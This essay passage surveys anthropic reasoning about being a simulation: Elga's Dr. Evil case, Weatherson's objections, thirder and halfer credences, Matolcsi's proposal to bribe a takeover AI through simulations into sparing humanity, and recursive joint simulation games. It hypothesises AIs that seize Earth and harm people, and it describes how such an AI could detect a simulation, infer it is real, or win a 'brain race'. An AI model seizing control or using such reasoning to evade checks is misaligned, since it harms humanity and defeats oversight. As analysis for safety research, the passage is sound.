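Elga calls two predicaments similar if they occur in the same possible world and feel exactly alike to the people in them. His principle, Indifference, requires equal credence in similar predicaments, so the reader of the message should be 50% confident that he is Dup. Elga rejects a stronger principle without the single-world restriction as absurd, because it would require you to be 50% confident that you are a brain in a vat, since some possible brain has experiences just like yours.

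Elga argues for Indifference with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man, Al, in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and doesn't affect the duplication. On waking, Al doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al or the duplicate. Since the coin doesn't affect who he is, learning that he is Al should leave his credence in heads at 10%. So being Al after tails is nine times as likely as being Al after heads. Elga thinks his credence in heads should also stay at 10% if he learns only that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. So being the duplicate after tails is also nine times as likely as being Al after heads. He is therefore equally likely to be either man if the coin landed tails, and since his overall credence in heads is 10%, he is also equally likely to be either man if it landed heads.

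The disputed step concerns his learning that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. To defend it, Elga supposes that the researchers let only one man wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. If the man who wakes trusts his memories of being Al, he will conclude that the coin landed heads. But the duplicate has the same memories and would conclude the same thing after tails. Elga says the man has learned nothing relevant to the coin and should stay 10% confident of heads. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) call this reasoning circular, because only someone who already accepts Indifference has grounds for the step.

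Weatherson's 2005 reply, *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises a different objection, that Indifference treats uncertainty about who one is as though it were risk. A roulette player faces risk, in his terms, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. People who wonder about the price of copper in twenty years face uncertainty, because they have no such reason to settle on a number. He would represent the reader's credence in being Dup by a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Giving the same range to being Dr. Evil treats the two possibilities alike without assigning each a probability of exactly one half.

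He uses a horse race to explain what goes wrong in Al's case. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the six horses. Before the race, she is one-sixth confident that the die showed two. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, so she knows that the die showed two if and only if horse two won. If she had no definite probability for horse two winning, she no longer has one for the die having shown two. Similarly, the man who wakes up learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Elga assumes that the coin's definite probability carries over to the man's identity, but the uncertainty about his identity could just as well carry over to the coin.

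Weatherson also shows that Indifference has a problem with infinitely many duplicates. Suppose each duplicate has a serial number, and one of them gives equal credence to having each number. That credence must be zero. But she is certain that she has some number, so her credences should add up to one, and zeros add up to zero. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since some probability theorists accept the result. The problem also matters little for bargaining, because a simulator can run only finitely many copies.

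### When to comply

Let c be an agent's credence that it is a simulation, R what it gains by complying if it is, and L what complying costs it if it is real. Complying has an expected gain of cR and an expected cost of (1 − c)L, so the agent should comply when

c > L/(L + R)

If torture would be nine times as bad for Dr. Evil as giving up his plans, he should surrender when c is above 0.1. Indifference puts c at 0.5, and Weatherson's range runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so the reader should surrender on either view. The dispute affects his choice only if the threshold falls inside that range, as it would if torture and surrender were equally bad. A CDT agent can use this calculation because, if the reader is Dup, surrendering causes the Force to spare him.

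Indifference applies only among agents in the same possible world, so it doesn't determine c when the agent is unsure whether any simulator exists. Suppose there is certainly one real agent, and a 1% chance that somebody is also running 1,000 simulations of it. On average there are ten simulations and one real agent, so a thirder's credence in being a simulation is 10/11. A halfer gives the simulator's existence a credence of 1% and divides that equally among the 1,001 agents, so a halfer's credence in being a simulation is just under 1%.

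| Rule | Credence in being a simulation | Complies if the reward R is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 0.91 | 0.1 × L |
| Halfing | 0.01 | 99 × L |

The simulator can bring a thirder's credence arbitrarily close to one by promising to run more copies. A halfer's credence never goes above 1%, so the simulator can persuade him only by offering a larger reward or convincing him that the simulator exists.

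### Paying an AI to spare humanity

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that has seized control of the Earth and has no wish to keep people alive. In another possible future, people succeed in building a very powerful AI that shares their aims, and they settle a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that these people simulate many civilisations on the verge of building advanced AI, accurately enough that a young AI inside can't tell it is in a simulation. If the AI takes over and leaves people free and unharmed on Earth, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, the simulators stop it and give it, at most, a computer to run on.

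Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, a stock example of a goal that is useless to people. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is a simulation. It should therefore spare humanity when c, the probability it assigns to being a simulation, is above 1/11, or about 9%.

In this scheme a real hostile AI exists only if people failed, and the simulations only if they succeeded. Let q be the probability that they succeeded, ignoring futures in which they succeed but run no simulations. A halfer's credence in being a simulation is q, so it spares humanity if q is above 9%. If people who succeed run 1,000 simulations, a thirder spares humanity if q is above 0.01%.

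Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of an AI that wants only to survive if it handed power to a successor that shares human aims. He would give it a 50% chance if it merely left people alone and at most a 25% chance if it didn't cooperate. Leaving people alone therefore raises a simulated AI's chance of survival by at least 25 percentage points. If doing so would lower a real AI's chance by one point, the threshold for c is 1/26, or about 4%.

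If the AI spares humanity, its real loss may be a delay rather than a planet, because the fastest way to start settling space might make the Earth uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable universe unreachable. If other civilisations are expanding towards us, he thinks the loss could be as much as one hundred-millionth. He believes enough people would give up one ten-millionth to protect their families, which is ten times the larger figure, so the threshold for a one-year delay is again about 9%.

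Matolcsi asks the AI to rewrite itself so that it will never harm people, before it becomes smart enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. As the AI spreads through space, it will become increasingly confident that it is real, because a simulator would be unlikely to simulate so large a world. If it could still change its mind, it would then take back the Earth. Rewriting itself early prevents this, even though the AI will later wish it hadn't made that plan.

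Matolcsi also acknowledges that, under the plan, people give up ten planets in a future where they succeeded in order to save one planet in a future where they failed. Someone who thinks that value grows in proportion to resources should reject that exchange. Matolcsi accepts it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

### Whether the winners could pay

Soares, who had earlier criticised simpler versions of the idea, replied to Matolcsi in the comments that running many simulations adds nothing to the plan, and that only the total number of planets offered matters. For an AI that reasons about totals, an offer of ten planets in each of a million simulations is worth the same as an offer of ten million planets in one simulation. The expected total is q × 10,000,000 planets in both cases.

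A halfer that follows CDT considers only the reward for the simulation it might be. If q is 1%, it turns down the ten planets, because 0.01 × 10 is less than 0.99 × 1, but would accept the ten million. An AI that wants only to survive has little use for extra planets, so if it is a thirder, many simulations with modest rewards work better. Matolcsi wants many simulations because the first AI to take over may not reason about totals. The best way to divide the reward therefore depends on facts about the AI that the people making the promise don't know.

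Soares's main doubt is about q. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and the successful people would be in different branches from the AI they are trying to influence. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success need not think that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because if success depends on how hard the technical problem is, the outcome could be the same in nearly all of them. Soares supposes that success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Successful branches would then have a combined weight of about one in 4 × 10^22, and even if their inhabitants offered the AI everything they own, it wouldn't be enough to get a single star for the people in the failed branches.

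Matolcsi answered that the paying civilisation need only resemble ours, so it could have split off from our history 200 years ago. Soares objected that civilisations that split off earlier succeed more often, but also have more doomed populations to rescue and less reason to care about us in particular. He agreed that 75 lucky events spread over fifty years would very likely be enough, since small events change who is born. For events starting now, he guessed that 75 wouldn't be enough, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

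If he is right about the recent past and no one in an earlier branch compensates the AI, a real AI that spares humanity is bargaining with partners that barely exist. It may still spare humanity as long as it can't work this out. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could tamper with the AI's estimate of humanity's chances, so that no AI could trust its own calculation that it should ignore the offer. He isn't sure this would be ethical.

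Hostile AIs will also want different rewards, some paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and Soares doubts that the survivors could work out which kind of AI killed people in another branch. Matolcsi replies that they don't have to. If they simulate each kind about as often as it arises and reward each simulation with whatever it wants, every kind has the same reason to comply.

Even wealthy survivors might not keep the promise. Wei Dai pointed out that nothing people do today binds their successors, and compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune to honour a solemn childhood promise. Wei Dai thought that even this fraction would seem large to people who could put every planet to good use. Another commenter argued that a young AI wouldn't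 know whether people would keep the promise either, so it would give the promise even odds and still accept the deal. With ten planets on offer, it would accept if being in a simulation was more than about a fifth as likely as being real.

### Rival simulators

Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with 100 brains in vats, each with the same experiences as his, and arranging to have them tortured if they surrendered. The reader of the message would then divide his credence among 102 positions. Surrendering would save him from torture in one of them and cause it in 100, so he should hold out. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that would be tortured if they held out, and Dr. Evil with millions that would be tortured if they surrendered. Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion because it makes the fate of the Earth depend on such a "brain race".

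If some simulators reward refusal, the agent has to subtract what they offer. Let c1 be its credence that its simulator rewards compliance by R1, and c2 its credence that its simulator rewards refusal by R2. It should comply when

c1R1 > c2R2 + (1 − c1 − c2)L

A commenter on Matolcsi's post proposed that a hostile AI could win such a race. Suppose people have a 1% chance of success and would then run a million simulations. If the AI runs ten million simulations of its younger self whenever it wins, that younger self will be about 99.9% confident that it isn't in one of the humans' simulations.

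But this doesn't change what a thirder should do if the AI's simulations offer no reward. They lower c1 and the credence in being real by the same proportion, and they add nothing to either side of the comparison. To change the decision, the AI would have to reward its simulated selves for harming people, and by more than people offer for sparing them. Matolcsi doubts that it would, because an AI that values every planet equally won't give up several planets to gain one, whereas some people would gladly do so to save the Earth.

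The commenter argued more generally that simulations can't give people more bargaining power than their chance of winning does. If Bob has a 1% chance of winning a fight over a pie, he can expect to negotiate for about 1% of it. Other commenters accepted this but thought that one hundred-millionth of the available resources would probably be enough to keep humanity alive. Soares replied that people wouldn't be the only ones making offers. A hostile AI elsewhere might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI here turned the Earth into staples, and many such offers could raise the amount needed to save the Earth beyond what people can offer.

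### Threats and offers

The day before the message arrives, Dr. Evil is certain of who he is, and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. He would bind himself to ignore all such messages if he could, because holding out would harm only Dup. After reading the message, he wishes he could surrender in case he is Dup. He takes the possibility of being a simulation into account ex post but not ex ante, which reverses the usual pattern in Newcomb's problem.

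A known policy of ignoring threats can also prevent them. If the Force foresees that Dup would hold out, it gains nothing by creating and torturing him, but it has a reason to make duplicates if Dr. Evil would surrender. As with blackmail, an agent does better with a policy that makes it less likely to be selected.

Matolcsi tries to keep his plan on the other side of that line. He wants every simulated AI to end up glad to have been created, even if it refuses to cooperate, partly for moral reasons and partly so that an AI that resists threats has no reason to resist him. If simulators skipped the AIs they expected to refuse, those AIs would lose a chance of ten planets and gain nothing. So, unlike Dr. Evil, an AI doesn't benefit from being known to refuse. One commenter still worried that tricking young AIs might provoke retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that the deal isn't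 a trick, because it benefits the AI and people in successful worlds really would keep their side of it.

### Seeing through the simulation

All of this depends on the agent being unable to tell that it is in a simulation. The earlier example had ten simulations for every real agent. Suppose that 99% of simulations notice some flaw, and that real agents never think they have found one. Then there is only one simulation that has noticed nothing for every ten real agents. For a thirder who sees no flaw, c falls from 0.91 to 0.09, and the reward needed for compliance rises from a tenth of L to ten times L.

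An AI that notices it is in a simulation would still behave well in exchange for ten planets. But a real AI that knows simulations are easy to recognise can infer that it is real. Matolcsi's simulators would therefore stop an AI that starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has made the required changes to itself.

An AI might also infer that it is real from the kind of AI it is. The simulators have to guess what kinds of AI other civilisations build. If they guess a trillion kinds for every kind that arises, they will rarely simulate the kinds that do. To make up for this, they would need to run a trillion times as many simulations and give a trillion times as many rewards. A defender of the plan can reply that a young AI knows no more than the simulators do about which kinds arise, so it can't tell whether it is a typical product of history or one of their bad guesses. The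 objection is therefore strongest if the AI can calculate which kinds arise better than its simulators can, which seems unlikely for a young AI.

### Simulations with other purposes

The simulators discussed so far run simulations in order to bargain, but traders could also use simulations run for entertainment or to study alternative histories. A simulation of the years just before a civilisation can make binding deals would show who ends up with power, what they want and whether they would trade. Its owner could sell this information to traders, who could then run fewer simulations themselves. One side of a 2026 debate about this concluded that if we are in a simulation, somebody is using it for acausal trade.

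Critics thought this was too confident. They argued that every decision theory from which acausal trade might be derived has serious problems. The simulators might follow a theory that doesn't recommend such trade, have nothing others want, or find that trading takes too many resources. People also sell only a small part of the information they produce that would be useful to others. The reply to the doubts about decision theory was that even CDT permits trade based on simulations, and EDT and updateless theories seem to support acausal trade more generally, so it would be enough for a few powerful agents to follow any of these theories.

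Simulations made for entertainment could also mislead. If a producer runs the same event ten times and keeps the most exciting result, traders who buy the recording will learn little about what usually happens.

The most interesting objection was that civilisations could free-ride. There may be far too many civilisations to simulate all of them, so a trader would simulate a sample and use statistics to decide how to treat the rest. A civilisation that nobody had simulated individually could then collect the benefits without giving anything in return, and if enough civilisations did this, the trade would collapse.

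The number of civilisations isn't a problem in itself. If each one simulates a million others, each has a million simulators on average, however many civilisations there are. If those simulators reward only the civilisations they see rewarding others, one that gives nothing loses all its rewards. But this argument works only if rewards depend on what each individual civilisation does. If traders reward a whole type of civilisation based on a sample, one member's giving nothing barely affects the result, and a member that reasons causally will give nothing.

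Conditional rewards are also harder to arrange than they look, because a trader can only find out whether a civilisation rewards those it simulates by simulating that civilisation while it runs its own simulations.

### Recursive joint simulation

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a version of this problem in which two AI agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Before they choose, a device runs both their programs and shows them how the simulated agents played. If the simulated agents have no such device, this doesn't help the real agents cooperate. An agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is real and that its choice can't influence the other agent, so it defects. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

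In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they choose, and so do the agents in that simulation. To keep the chain finite, the device runs each further simulation only with probability p. When it doesn't run another, the agents at the deepest level choose without seeing a simulation. The pair above them sees what they did and chooses next, and so on up to the real agents, who have seen every earlier result. Only the real agents' choices have payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

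Any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs here as in a repeated game with discount factor p, where each round counts p times as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. The probability that the real agents choose after seeing exactly k simulations is p^k(1 − p), which is also the weight of round k + 1 in the repeated game once the weights are scaled to add up to one.

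Suppose both agents have Dorothea's payoffs from the twins' dilemma: 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, cooperating unless they have seen somebody defect in a simulation. If both keep to it, each gets 3. An agent who defects gets 5 if she is real. If she is a simulation, everyone above her sees the defection and defects too, so the real agents get 2 each. If p is the probability that she is a simulation, the expected payoff from defecting is 5(1 − p) + 2p, or 5 − 3p, which is less than 3 when p is above 2/3.

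| Probability p of a further simulation | Average number of simulations | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3 | 2.03 |

The threshold for complying gives the same answer. An agent who cooperates loses 2 if she is real and gains 1 for her real counterpart if she is a simulation, so L/(L + R) is 2/3. Her credence in being a simulation is p, however many simulations she has watched, because the device had the same chance of adding another level above her each time.

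Thirders and halfers agree on this credence. In any run of the device, only one pair of agents chooses after seeing exactly seven simulations, so no other copy of an agent who has seen seven is in the same situation. Both rules then reduce to ordinary conditional probability. (Kovarik and colleagues mention a less common form of halfing that gives a different answer, but it does so in ordinary repeated games too.) Matolcsi's AI has no such number to distinguish it from the other simulations, so the choice of rule affects its decision a lot.

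Even a CDT agent, who would defect against her twin, can cooperate here, because a simulated agent's choice appears on a screen and causes the agents above her to respond. Unlike Dup, the simulated agents don't fear for themselves. This device works only on agents that care about what happens in the real world, whereas Elga's threat of torture would not influence an agent that cared only about that.

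Two players can get a similar result without sharing a device if each submits a program that can run the other's. Oesterheld proposed one in 2019 that cooperates with small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. With the same payoffs, a program that always defects gets 5ε + 2(1 − ε) against it, which is less than 3 if ε is below 1/3. So this program, too, has to simulate its opponent more than two-thirds of the time. Joint simulation can support a wider range of agreements, and it works for any number of players.

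### Unfair agreements and limited budgets

The wider range includes bad agreements. Folk theorems show that in repeated games, players who care enough about later rounds can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. The same holds for recursive joint simulation when p is high enough. For example, one agent could defect whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, insist that the other cooperate even then, and threaten to defect forever if the other refuses. When p is close to one, the exploited agent gets about 2.7 and the exploiter about 3.2. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

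Kovarik and colleagues expect that in practice the device would leave everyone better off, because each player has to hand her choice over to a program before the device can simulate it, and she would presumably refuse if she expected to lose. Being able to refuse protects her from outcomes worse than not using the device, but not from the exploiter, because 2.7 is still more than the 2 she would get without the device, when both players would defect.

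A fixed limit on the number of simulations destroys cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the device runs each simulation with probability 0.8 but never runs more than three. Then 51% of the time, the real agents see three simulations before they choose. Agents who have seen three know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have seen two know that those who see three will defect regardless, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies to agents who have seen one or none. Cooperation therefore requires that there be no limit, or at least that the limit be uncertain enough that agents never learn they have reached it.

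The agents must also be unable to recognise a simulation, which is easy to ensure for simple programs. Kovarik and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who would each give a lot to a charity if the other did too. Each sends a program to Cecile, whom they both trust. The programs read a list of earlier donations and return an amount up to $100,000, and Cecile pays out whatever the top-level programs choose. Since their only input is a list of numbers, the programs can't distinguish a simulated run from one that will move real money. If the programs had to make the payments through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would also need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

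Distant civilisations have no Cecile, so each would have to guess the other's program and run its own simulations, with no shared record of what the simulated agents did.
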